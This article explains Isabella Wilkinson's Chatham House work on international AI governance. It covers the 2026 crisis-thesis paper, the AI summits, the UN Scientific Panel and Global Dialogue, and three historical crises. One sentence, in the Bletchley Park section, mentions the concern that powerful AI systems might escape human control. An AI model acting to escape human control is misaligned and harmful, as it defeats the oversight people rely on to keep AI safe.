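# Isabella Wilkinson's work on AI governance and international cooperation

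## Who Isabella Wilkinson is and what the work consists of

Isabella Wilkinson is a research fellow at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, and studies how states and companies make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) across national borders. The longest piece of this work is a research paper with four authors. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding international rules on AI may become politically possible only after a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious for governments and companies, and that both should prepare for that moment now. Several shorter pieces deal with the United Nations (UN), AI summits and the technology deal that the United States and Britain struck in September 2025, though Wilkinson's authorship is certain for only some of them.

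The "Wilkinson" in the 2026 paper's short citation is its first author, Rowan Wilkinson, not Isabella. Rowan is a research associate in the same programme as Isabella and, according to Rowan's Chatham House staff profile, has a background in humanitarian work and international development, including earlier jobs with the UN and international charities. Isabella is the third of the four authors, after Alex Krasodomski, who directs the programme, and before Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval, a fellow who studies how countries can develop their own AI. The paper does not assign chapters to individual authors, so its claims belong to all four.

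### Chatham House and its Digital Society Programme

Wilkinson works in the Digital Society Programme at Chatham House, a charity founded in 1920 and formally named the Royal Institute of International Affairs. Chatham House publishes research on world politics and brings officials, companies and researchers together to discuss it. The programme does the same for technology, based on the premise that private companies increasingly shape the global technology agenda alongside states. *Digital Society Programme*, Chatham House's description of the programme, lists AI governance, the role of industry, data governance and disinformation among its research areas.

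The 2026 paper carries a notice that Chatham House "does not express opinions of its own" and that the authors are responsible for what they write, so "Chatham House argues" can only mean that the institute published the argument. The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported the project, and anonymous reviewers commented on the text. Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed crisis experts in 2025, but the footnotes identify the experts only by number, so readers cannot judge how much weight to give a particular remark.

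The programme had worked on the same problem before, under the name Digital Society Initiative. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) collected nine essays on achieving responsible AI. One of them, by Elliot Jones, considered a "CERN for AI", an international research organisation modelled on the European particle physics laboratory. Isabella Wilkinson did not contribute to the collection. The 2026 paper returns to the proposal and argues that a formal international organisation for crisis response may become feasible one day, but that under present politics the existing national institutes are a better place to start.

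### From cybercrime to AI companies

Wilkinson worked on cybersecurity before AI. Chatham House's profile of Wilkinson lists an earlier post as research associate in the International Security Programme, covering cybersecurity, cybercrime and gender, and a place on the editorial team of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Wilkinson had studied international relations and history at the London School of Economics, then democracy and governance at Georgetown University. According to a contributor's note in the journal, Wilkinson was a visiting fellow at The Hague Program for International Cybersecurity in 2023.

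The main negotiation in that field at the time was over a UN treaty against cybercrime. Chatham House's *What is the UN cybercrime treaty and why does it matter?* (2023), an explainer from the institute's cyber policy work whose author is unconfirmed, shows what such diplomacy involves. Russia, China and several other states wanted the treaty to cover a long list of offences, including some kinds of online speech. The EU's members, the US, the UK, Japan and Australia wanted a short list of crimes that depend on computers, because repressive governments could use a long one against their critics. States also disagreed about whether the treaty should mention gender. Chile, Canada and the UK wanted it to, and other states opposed any mention. In an article on extradition, such wording could let a state refuse to hand over a suspect who would face punishment on account of gender. Delegates were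 to seek consensus and, failing that, to decide by a two-thirds majority vote. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024.

Wilkinson's signed work from those years is slight. The journal's editorial *From the editor* (2024) names Wilkinson as the interviewer of Will Middleton, head of the cyber policy department at the UK Foreign Office, on how Britain helps other countries build their cybersecurity. Wilkinson also wrote a book review, *The private is political: networked privacy and social media*, titled after the book it reviews. In the book, Marwick (2023) argues that people cannot protect their privacy online by individual effort, and that social media and data technologies expose what others know and share about a person. Marwick treats privacy as a matter of social justice because these technologies do most harm to groups such as immigrants, the poor and victims of harassment.

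Since then, Wilkinson's main focus has shifted from states to companies. She is writing a doctorate in public policy at Oxford. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the university's school of public policy, it concerns collective action among companies in the international bodies that make decisions on the security of advanced AI systems. A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain from a joint effort, but each does better by leaving the effort to the rest. AI companies fit this description well. All of them might be safer if each reported dangerous failures promptly, but the first to report may help its rivals and attract regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the same incentives in the 2026 paper, writing that competition rewards secrecy and speed, and that companies also have security reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses in their systems.

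Companies do sometimes act together. The 2026 paper mentions the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of 2018 and the AI Elections Accord of 2024, a joint attempt to counter the misuse of AI around elections. A study of collective action has to explain why cooperation appears in one case and fails in another. Wilkinson was still a doctoral candidate in March 2026, so the project has no published findings yet. Wilkinson has also raised the question in remarks to the press. Hot Point's *India’s AI Summit Brings Big Names, Little Impact* (2026), a blog's copy of a news article, quotes Wilkinson calling full global consensus on AI "a far cry from reality" and describing the core issue as how to give countries and companies a reason to sit down at the same table.

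### The vocabulary of AI governance

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. The deadlock in the 2026 paper's title is mostly over frontier AI, since Wilkinson and colleagues accept that states can still coordinate in narrow domains and note that less capable AI is spreading worldwide. A few companies hold most of the control over frontier AI. Google and OpenAI build models, Nvidia and TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the data centres that other firms rent.

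Governance is *multilateral* when many states conduct it among themselves, as at the UN, and *multistakeholder* when companies, civil society groups and technical experts join states in making decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, further distinguishes intergovernmental bodies that admit every state from "minilateral" ones, which are small groups of like-minded states. In practice the types mix. States negotiated and adopted the cybercrime treaty, but companies and civil society groups shaped it through statements, consultations and side events. The UN's newest forum for AI is also mixed. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which states, technology companies and civil society are to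 meet once a year.

The AI summit series is a looser arrangement. Governments hosted summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and companies attended all four. The meetings have grown much larger. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the New Delhi conference and exhibition, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026).

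A *binding* rule creates a legal duty. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a statute binds the people and firms under its jurisdiction. A *voluntary* rule rests on a promise, and whoever breaks it risks embarrassment or lost trust but no legal penalty. The EU's AI Act, completed in 2024, is binding. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties on transparency, safety and security, is voluntary, and most of the major AI companies have agreed to follow it. A binding rule may still be unenforceable, because a state can break a treaty that no court or inspector has the power to uphold. For this reason, the 2026 paper usually calls for rules that are both binding and enforceable.

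An *AI safety institute*, or in some countries an AI security institute, is a public body that tests advanced models and advises its government on their risks. Britain founded one in 2023 with £100 million over two years and later changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The institutes matter because regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to examine frontier models themselves, and so depend on what developers report or choose to show them. The institutes have agreements with the leading companies that give them access other public bodies lack, and they work together across borders on benchmarks and joint tests. Their role so far has been to advise and monitor risks, not to regulate.

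*Middle powers* is the vaguest of these terms. *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, Wilkinson's Just Security article on the US–UK deal, uses it for countries that lack the AI capacity of the United States and China but want to influence, develop and use the technology in their own interest. The United States and China together hold over 90 percent of the world's AI supercomputers. The 2026 paper puts more stress on diplomacy, and describes middle powers as useful neutral hosts, swing votes and holders of chokepoints in the supply chain. Its examples include Canada, Germany, India, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. A country can be strong in diplomacy and weak in AI capacity, or the reverse. Switzerland, for instance, can host a negotiation regardless of how many AI chips it has.

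### Publications and authorship

The table lists the signed pieces together with two unsigned comments that bear on the same argument.

| Date | Work | Type | Author | Thesis or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Interview with Will Middleton | Journal interview | Isabella Wilkinson, as interviewer | How the UK supports other countries' cybersecurity |
| January 2025 | Review of Marwick | Book review | Isabella Wilkinson | The book treats online privacy as a collective problem of social justice |
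| 18 September 2025 | Chatham House on the UN's AI bodies | Expert comment | Unconfirmed | The new bodies have little power but could set agendas and norms |
| Autumn 2025 | Just Security on the US–UK deal | Article | Isabella Wilkinson | Britain gave up influence over AI that it had no need to give up |
| 18 February 2026 | Chatham House on AI summits | Expert comment | Unconfirmed | Smaller and regional meetings are more likely to produce solutions |
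| 30 March 2026 | Wilkinson and colleagues | Research paper | Rowan Wilkinson, Alex Krasodomski, Isabella Wilkinson, Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval | Binding rules may have to wait for a crisis, so governments and companies should prepare |

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is the only research paper among these pieces. It is nearly 40 pages long and includes case studies and footnotes. The two comments take about four minutes each to read, and the book review is three pages long.

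The evidence for the attributions also varies in strength. RePEc, an online index of research publications, lists the journal's contents from 2019 to January 2026, with one item under Isabella Wilkinson's name, the review of Marwick. It appeared in the January 2025 issue and is probably the same item that the publisher put online in 2024. The index lists the Middleton interview under "The Editors", so its attribution to Isabella Wilkinson depends on the editorial. Rowan Wilkinson also appears in the index, with a review of *The tech coup* in the next issue, so a search by surname alone returns work by both.

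The article on the US–UK deal is almost certainly Isabella Wilkinson's. Just Security's *Isabella Wilkinson*, the author page at that American law and policy journal, lists one article, and it appears under the same picture caption, of Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, as *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*

No comparable evidence ties Wilkinson to the two Chatham House comments. They come from the right institute and cover the right subjects. The one on the UN is about whether the UN's new bodies could warn of a looming AI catastrophe and broker the cooperation needed to prevent it, which closely anticipates the 2026 paper. But colleagues share arguments, so the similarity does not establish who wrote the comments. They are best cited as Chatham House comments, meaning only that the institute published them.

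## Why summits and the UN have not produced binding rules

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the deadlock to the interests of the leading states and companies, not to a lack of foresight. They describe four barriers to agreement: the gap in money and expertise between AI companies and the governments that would have to regulate them, the rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, and the loss of agreed facts and shared values.

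### Rivalry, weak institutions and disputed facts

The US has little to gain from a treaty on frontier AI. It hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them under its own laws, though at present it prefers not to. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is meant to shield the industry from hard regulation, and the president has tried to stop individual American states from passing AI laws. China, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, cannot accept outside access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. An enforceable agreement needs some way to check compliance, which for AI could mean letting outsiders examine those weights.

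They cite no source for this and do not give the reason. The reason is probably that weights are easy to copy and anyone with a copy can run the model, so an inspection could leak the model to a rival. American companies would have the same worry. The claim is also too broad, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes other countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Inspecting weights that anyone can download does China no harm, so the objection must concern unreleased models and the methods used to train them.

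Both positions rest on the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, or a "superintelligence" beyond it, would gain an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this will accept a limit only if it can verify that the other side is keeping to it, and China refuses verification. The race also affects countries outside it. Many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and put access to it ahead of writing their own rules, and middle powers worry that they too could lose access because of strict rules.

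A treaty also needs a body to negotiate and enforce it, and Wilkinson and colleagues find none capable of this. The UN generally cannot override a sovereign state on technology. It lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and spending cuts are making this worse. It also tends to work by consensus, which lets the most reluctant states weaken a text until it commits countries to very little. Critics made this complaint about the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. Meanwhile, the US has withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization, and China is strengthening parallel institutions of its own.

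The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, but few other governments have copied it. Europe has little chip manufacturing and few frontier companies, so critics accuse it of regulating an industry in which it has little at stake. Many governments that might have followed the EU have given up on hard regulation, or looked to other regional bodies or to deals with Washington and Beijing.

Even governments that want binding rules would have to agree on what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Companies do most of the testing themselves and have commercial reasons to withhold the results. Researchers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Trust in governments, the media and scientific institutions has also fallen across democracies, so official assessments persuade fewer people. States that disagree about whether a model is dangerous will not agree on a limit, and they cannot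 enforce one if they cannot tell whether someone has broken it.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that shared values are giving way to economic bargains, even between the US and Europe. Their example is Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that presents cooperation as a matter of secure supply chains and economic advantage. This part of the argument is less convincing, because the US and the Soviet Union shared few values yet both signed binding conventions on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl disaster, a case the paper itself uses. Wilkinson and colleagues also mention the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks a coalition built on interests might be stronger than one built on values.

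These barriers are the paper's main reason for doubting that better-designed summits would achieve much. An organiser can change the guest list, agenda and wording of the final statement, but not what the United States would give up by accepting limits or what China would expose by accepting inspectors. In a 2024 policy paper for *International Affairs*, Roberts likewise found ambitious proposals for new AI institutions geopolitically unrealistic, but preferred to strengthen the existing bodies.

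### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit, a closed event about risk, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. O'Sullivan wrote beforehand in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the main concern was that powerful systems might escape human control or help someone design a bioweapon. The participating governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, which gave them a common vocabulary for frontier risks. Perrigo reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (2023) that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though with few details. The main result of the 2024 Seoul summit was a commitment to build a network of AI safety institutes from ten countries and the EU.

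The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to investment and adoption. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, criticised the summit for replacing caution with boosterism and said it had revealed deep fractures. The US did not join the final statement. A year later, the New Delhi summit drew 300,000 people, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an article by participants from Brookings, a Washington think tank. They found it more of a trade show than a policy conference. India wanted to present its own AI industry and to give developing countries a larger voice.

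During the New Delhi summit, Chatham House predicted that the meeting would probably produce no meaningful agreement on governance. The summit series had taken in more countries, companies and organisations each year, and safety now competed for attention with promises to spread AI faster. The Indian programme had seven themes, which the organisers called chakras. Some critics feared that the summit was sidelining civil society groups, some of which planned to attend fringe events instead.

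The prediction was right about binding rules. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations backed a nonbinding text on inclusive, human-centric AI, and described the summit week as stronger on investment than on binding commitments. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

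Both the US and China unexpectedly endorsed it. Brookings took the American signature as a possible sign that Washington will support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said at the same summit that the US totally rejects global governance of AI. The US gave up nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence against the deadlock.

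Overcrowding is also a doubtful explanation for the lack of binding rules. The Bletchley Park summit was small, closed and devoted to safety, and it produced no binding rules either. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) said beforehand that the summit would not deliver an international regulatory framework. The growth of later summits may have pushed safety down the agenda, but the conflict of interests that Wilkinson and colleagues describe existed from the start.

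### Whether small meetings would do better

Chatham House proposed that experts and regional groups work out solutions in small meetings, test them and later take them to the large summits, an approach it called "splintering to scale". Scientists might reach agreement where diplomats cannot, because findings from a scientist-led body can win trust in rival countries. One example of this approach was the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Chinese scientists attend and which brings no national prestige to a host. Others were work on technical safety standards and civil society groups' efforts to draft red lines. States known for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then promote the results.

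The comment concedes that global governance needs the support of Washington and Beijing. Small meetings therefore could not replace a treaty between the two, but could have usable proposals ready if the politics change. The comment also warns that small meetings could reproduce existing inequalities of power, but does not explain how to avoid this.

There is some evidence that a small group's rules can spread. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then built a reporting framework around it. According to Brookings, companies and other organisations have submitted reports, and work on a second version is under way. Outsiders can use a framework like this because it is practical and takes little effort.

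The history of international tax rules is less encouraging. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, says that many countries came to see the OECD's plan for dividing taxing rights as unfair and are now pursuing a UN tax convention. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that many of them want the UN to handle AI so that they do not end up depending on technology and rules they had no part in making. On this view, if a small group drafts a rule and extends it to other countries later, most countries see it too late to change it.

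A meeting whose participants are chosen for their expertise will still tend to draw on the countries that are already ahead, because few people outside the leading companies and a handful of public institutes have examined the most capable models closely. A neutral host such as Switzerland can invite a wider group but cannot give everyone in it the same access to the models.

Small meetings therefore look most promising on technical questions. A common format for reporting AI incidents, for instance, is useful to a country even if others designed it. Red lines are more political, and a government that had no say in them may reasonably ask whether they cover the harms its citizens face. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, proposed that flexible networks continue their work on AI policy and safety while the UN concentrates on access to AI and on building countries' capacity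 to use it. That would avoid adding a layer of UN supervision, but poorer countries would still receive technology under rules that others wrote.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

General Assembly resolution A/79/325 of August 2025, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, lets every member state take part in the discussion. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research, without conducting their own, and publish an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

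The obvious model for the UN's AI Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments take six to seven years. The AI Panel has to work much faster, which leaves less time for review. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel, so its members must write their own procedures. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Countries agreed much more widely on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

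The Global Dialogue covers subjects such as differences in AI capacity between countries, transparency and open-source models. Military AI is outside the mandate of both bodies. In its September 2025 comment, Chatham House considered military uses too politicised for progress among many states, so excluding them probably made the resolution easier to pass. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital protect its network or an army attack one, and the resolution leaves unclear how the UN should treat it.

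The comment called the new bodies a symbolic triumph but "mostly powerless", and said that neither could enforce anything. It said a proposed fund to help developing countries obtain AI faced large obstacles, including American cuts to UN funding. It also raised the concern that, as the US withdrew, China might use its ties with developing countries to promote strict sovereignty and state control of technology. The comment still expressed hope for new norms, which can influence governments without binding them.

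Chatham House welcomed the role that companies and civil society would have in the Dialogue, and urged the secretariat to help them participate meaningfully while addressing concerns about corporate lobbying. Holding the meetings alongside existing summits would make it easier for these groups to attend, but holding them in Geneva and New York could exclude people who cannot afford the trip or get a visa.

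The comment reported that the secretariat, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology firms. The resolution contains commitments to transparency and to avoiding conflicts of interest, but some experts doubted that the bodies could stay independent. Companies have information that the Dialogue needs, which is a good reason to invite them, but letting them pay for the staff who organise it would give them a less visible kind of influence. According to Oweke, however, member states refused to entrust the Panel's support to that office and turned instead to a working group drawn from several UN agencies.

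### What the UN process has produced so far

The consensus behind the resolution lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the US demanded a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the US in opposition. The September comment had raised concerns about both the American retreat from multilateral bodies and China's growing influence at the UN, and it was the US that openly broke the consensus. The vote showed that the US could not stop the Panel, though it can ignore what the Panel publishes.

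The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days after the Panel's first report. The Panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and many at company level. Chatham House reported in August that the meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Small coalitions could work on shared problems such as detecting deepfakes, and other countries could adopt the results. Costa Rica suggested that national systems reach a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use.

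This is close to the earlier proposal for small meetings, with the UN as a place where countries outside a coalition can learn about its work and question it. It could reduce the inequality of power but not remove it. According to the August comment, the arrangement cannot bind the US or China and would probably be most useful to everyone else.

The case for expecting more from the UN rests on its process for following up each meeting, which the AI summits lack. In Oweke's account, summaries of the Dialogues in Geneva and New York feed into consultations where governments are to identify common priorities. These priorities then inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, expected between October 2027 and August 2028. Member states could then have the Dialogue negotiate agreed outcomes, open talks on an international legal instrument, or close the new bodies if they decide they have failed.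 In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, a paper from a New York University research centre, De Mooij (2026) also argues that the UN must lead, and proposes an agenda and a structure for the Dialogue.

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) rejects the focus on the US and China, arguing that it leads Western policymakers to overlook a distributed form of governance in which many forums apply AI to the same problems without demanding uniform rules. Such cooperation exists, but Wilkinson and colleagues already allow for it in narrow domains, and it does not restrain frontier AI companies.

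Oweke's sequence could plausibly produce a roadmap, meaning an agreed list of priorities with a timetable. A legal instrument is much less likely to include the US, which voted against even the Panel's membership. Other states could agree to one without the US, but it would leave out the country with the most powerful AI companies.

### The Manchester Compact

The latest attempt at a global agreement goes through the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies that includes both the US and China. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be the centrepiece of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent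 experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

Burnham hopes that the G20 will sign the Compact at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham made the call days after a cyberattack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, an attack he said AI tools had enabled. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants the international agreement before dedicated British legislation, so a delay in reaching the agreement could also delay the legislation.

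The G20 avoids some of the faults of the AI summits because it is far smaller than the New Delhi gathering and has a permanent place in diplomacy. But Burnham faces the same two governments there, the US and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both on board. In September President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

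Much will depend on what the guardrail about independent checks requires. If it remains a general principle, Washington and Beijing could sign it as easily as they signed the New Delhi Declaration. If it gives outside experts a right to examine unreleased models, it would face American opposition to international rules and, if Wilkinson and colleagues are right, China's refusal to open its models to inspection.

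## How a crisis could make binding rules possible

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding rules may have to wait for a crisis. They think such rules may become feasible once governments and companies stand to lose more by doing nothing than by coordinating. They do not want a crisis, and they do not expect one to be enough. In their reading of history, crises often produce some kind of governance, but how good it is depends heavily on what institutions and technical experts have prepared beforehand.

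In this argument, a crisis changes the choice leaders face, so they don't have to become wiser to accept binding rules. A government that refuses limits today is weighing a certain loss of commercial or military advantage against a harm that may never happen. After a disaster, the harm is no longer hypothetical, governments have less time to decide, and those who would normally veto an agreement find it harder to do so.

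The thesis claims that a crisis could open the way to binding rules and, much more strongly, that such rules may come only after one. One existing agreement counts against the stronger claim. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024 without a crisis prompting it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, thought the draft more promising than voluntary initiatives because states that ratify it would have to implement it in domestic law. They also warned that ratification of the Council's conventions tends to be slow, and that states left out of the drafting had refused to join earlier ones. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. It does little to restrain the development of frontier AI, so the stronger claim may still hold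 for rules that would restrain it.

### Focusing events and the four factors

A focusing event is a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds public attention. The term comes from political science research on how problems reach the agenda. Such an event can expose hidden risks, change what leaders think they stand to lose and briefly upset the usual distribution of power. The opportunity for change is short because public attention fades, interest groups regroup or another crisis takes over.

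Wilkinson and colleagues sort possible AI crises into the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by scientists from many countries. In a case of malicious use, a small group might engineer a pathogen with AI's help. In a malfunction, an autonomous weapon might misidentify its target and start a conflict. The third category, systemic risk, arises when societies depend on AI. If the main AI providers all failed at once, the banks, hospitals and food distributors that rely on them could fail too. One kind of crisis can also set off another, as when a cyberattack causes a market panic.

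Wilkinson and colleagues argue that four factors, operating roughly in sequence, decide whether a shock leads to effective rules. The first is framing. People have to see the incident as a collective international threat rather than an isolated failure. British policymakers, for instance, framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which let them use resources that were otherwise unavailable.

Someone then needs the authority to act, and others have to accept that authority as legitimate, or the response will stall. Decisions also need an existing pathway, such as a legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure. After the Chernobyl disaster, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave states a place to negotiate. The main participants also need incentives to keep the new rules after the emergency. This often depends on people who push for a policy, build a coalition around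 it and make it hard to reverse.

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, lasting rules are also more likely when the problem is undeniable, harms all major powers equally, and falls in a field where people already trust the experts and bodies for coordination already exist. Governments can build expertise and institutions in advance, but they cannot choose whom a crisis will hurt or whether its cause will be plain.

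### Three past crises

The historical evidence comes from desk research and the 2025 expert interviews. Wilkinson and colleagues picked three crises that differed in global impact, in how much outcomes in one place depended on those elsewhere, and in the kind of response. They call the response to the 2007–08 financial crisis interventionist, the one to the WannaCry cyberattack networked, and the one to COVID-19 improvised. Their footnotes cite interviewees for WannaCry and COVID-19 but none for the financial crisis, so that case appears to rest on published sources.

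The financial crisis began with the collapse of the American market in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to risky borrowers. It spread through the banking system and wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and the Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker predecessor. The US passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators from the main financial centres agreed the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Regulators also began to score the largest banks by their importance to the financial system. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

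Wilkinson and colleagues think the 2008 financial crisis met all the conditions. They write that all major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at once, that officials understood how the trouble spread, and that central banks already had the means to act. The harm was less equal than their account suggests, since China's banks came through largely intact and most of the damage there came from lost exports. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules.

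The case is also weaker evidence for binding international rules than it first appears, because Basel III has no legal force of its own and binds banks only where national authorities write it into domestic rules. Authorities in most major financial centres have done so. The equivalent for AI would be a common standard that the United States and China each enforced at home. That would avoid China's objection to outside inspectors, but each government would have to trust the other's regulators.

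Chernobyl is a better example of a crisis that led to binding agreements, though Wilkinson and colleagues mention it only briefly. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, states adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing help after an accident. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994. If AI took the same course, a duty to report incidents would come years before any limit on what companies may build.

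WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit about a third of the trusts that run England's public health services, led to cancelled appointments and operations, and cost the National Health Service £92 million. By one estimate, it cost around $8 billion worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. By the evening of the attack, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Officials later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

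Companies led the first response to WannaCry together with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which was new but had enough technical credibility to coordinate. Britain then centralised its handling of cyber crises and gave cyber risks a place in its central emergency unit. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping states clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. However, their own footnote dates the UN's norms for state behaviour in cyberspace to 2015, two years before WannaCry, so the attack can at most have strengthened those norms.

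COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce a common response. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, while China imposed mandatory quarantines and mass screening. Governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another, and people disagreed about where the virus came from and which experts to believe. WHO members have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that its guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness is missing or non-binding.

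| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shared by all major powers | Largely | Partly; it spread at random and hit some organisations much harder | Yes, but governments put national interests first |
| Clear causes | Yes | Yes for the software flaw; attribution came later | No; the origin remains in dispute |
| Trusted expertise | Yes, in central banks and regulators | Yes, at least in Britain | No; expertise became a political issue |
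| Institutions already in place | Yes | In Britain, but not internationally | Only a weak WHO |
| Result | Dodd-Frank, Basel III and the Financial Stability Board | Reforms in Britain, little international change | Separate national responses and a weak agreement |

### How far the cases support the thesis

The pattern in the table fits the thesis, but three cases chosen for contrast cannot show how often crises lead to good rules. That would require a much longer list of crises, including those that changed nothing. Since all three start with a crisis, they also cannot show that rules fail to appear without one.

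It is also unclear from the cases which condition matters most. The response to COVID-19 lacked several of them, so it is impossible to tell whether disputed causes, distrust of experts or a weak WHO did the most damage. WannaCry is slightly more informative, because Britain had a capable institution and changed a great deal, while very little changed internationally, where there was no such institution. But this is only one comparison, and Wilkinson and colleagues drew their conditions from the same three cases they use to illustrate them.

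What counts as success is also unclear, because Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately avoid defining good governance. They say the response to the financial crisis succeeded but acknowledge that people still dispute this, although the scale of the reforms is not in dispute.

They themselves cite climate change as a failure. States have committed to far less than the problem requires, and disputes over responsibility, conflicting interests and the expense of acting have often stalled negotiations. Climate change is an imperfect counterexample because it builds up slowly, without a single moment of shock. But it shows that severe damage may not be enough when the countries that would have to pay are not the ones that suffer most.

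An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. Companies hold most of the evidence about how their models fail, and even they cannot fully explain a model's behaviour, so the cause of a disaster might stay in dispute for months. The harm could also fall on only one country. If an American model brought down part of the American power grid, Beijing might see it as a rival's setback and Washington might suspect sabotage. An incident with an autonomous weapon would probably lead one state to blame another.

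Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results from economic and infrastructure crises that hit all major powers alike. They also think it is easier to coordinate a response to a narrow technical crisis than to broad disruption. A crisis could meet both conditions if it affected many countries but only one sector, such as an AI failure that froze financial markets around the world. Few of the other scenarios fit as well. A pandemic engineered with AI, for example, would threaten every country, but governments would have to respond through the same health institutions that failed to coordinate them in 2020.

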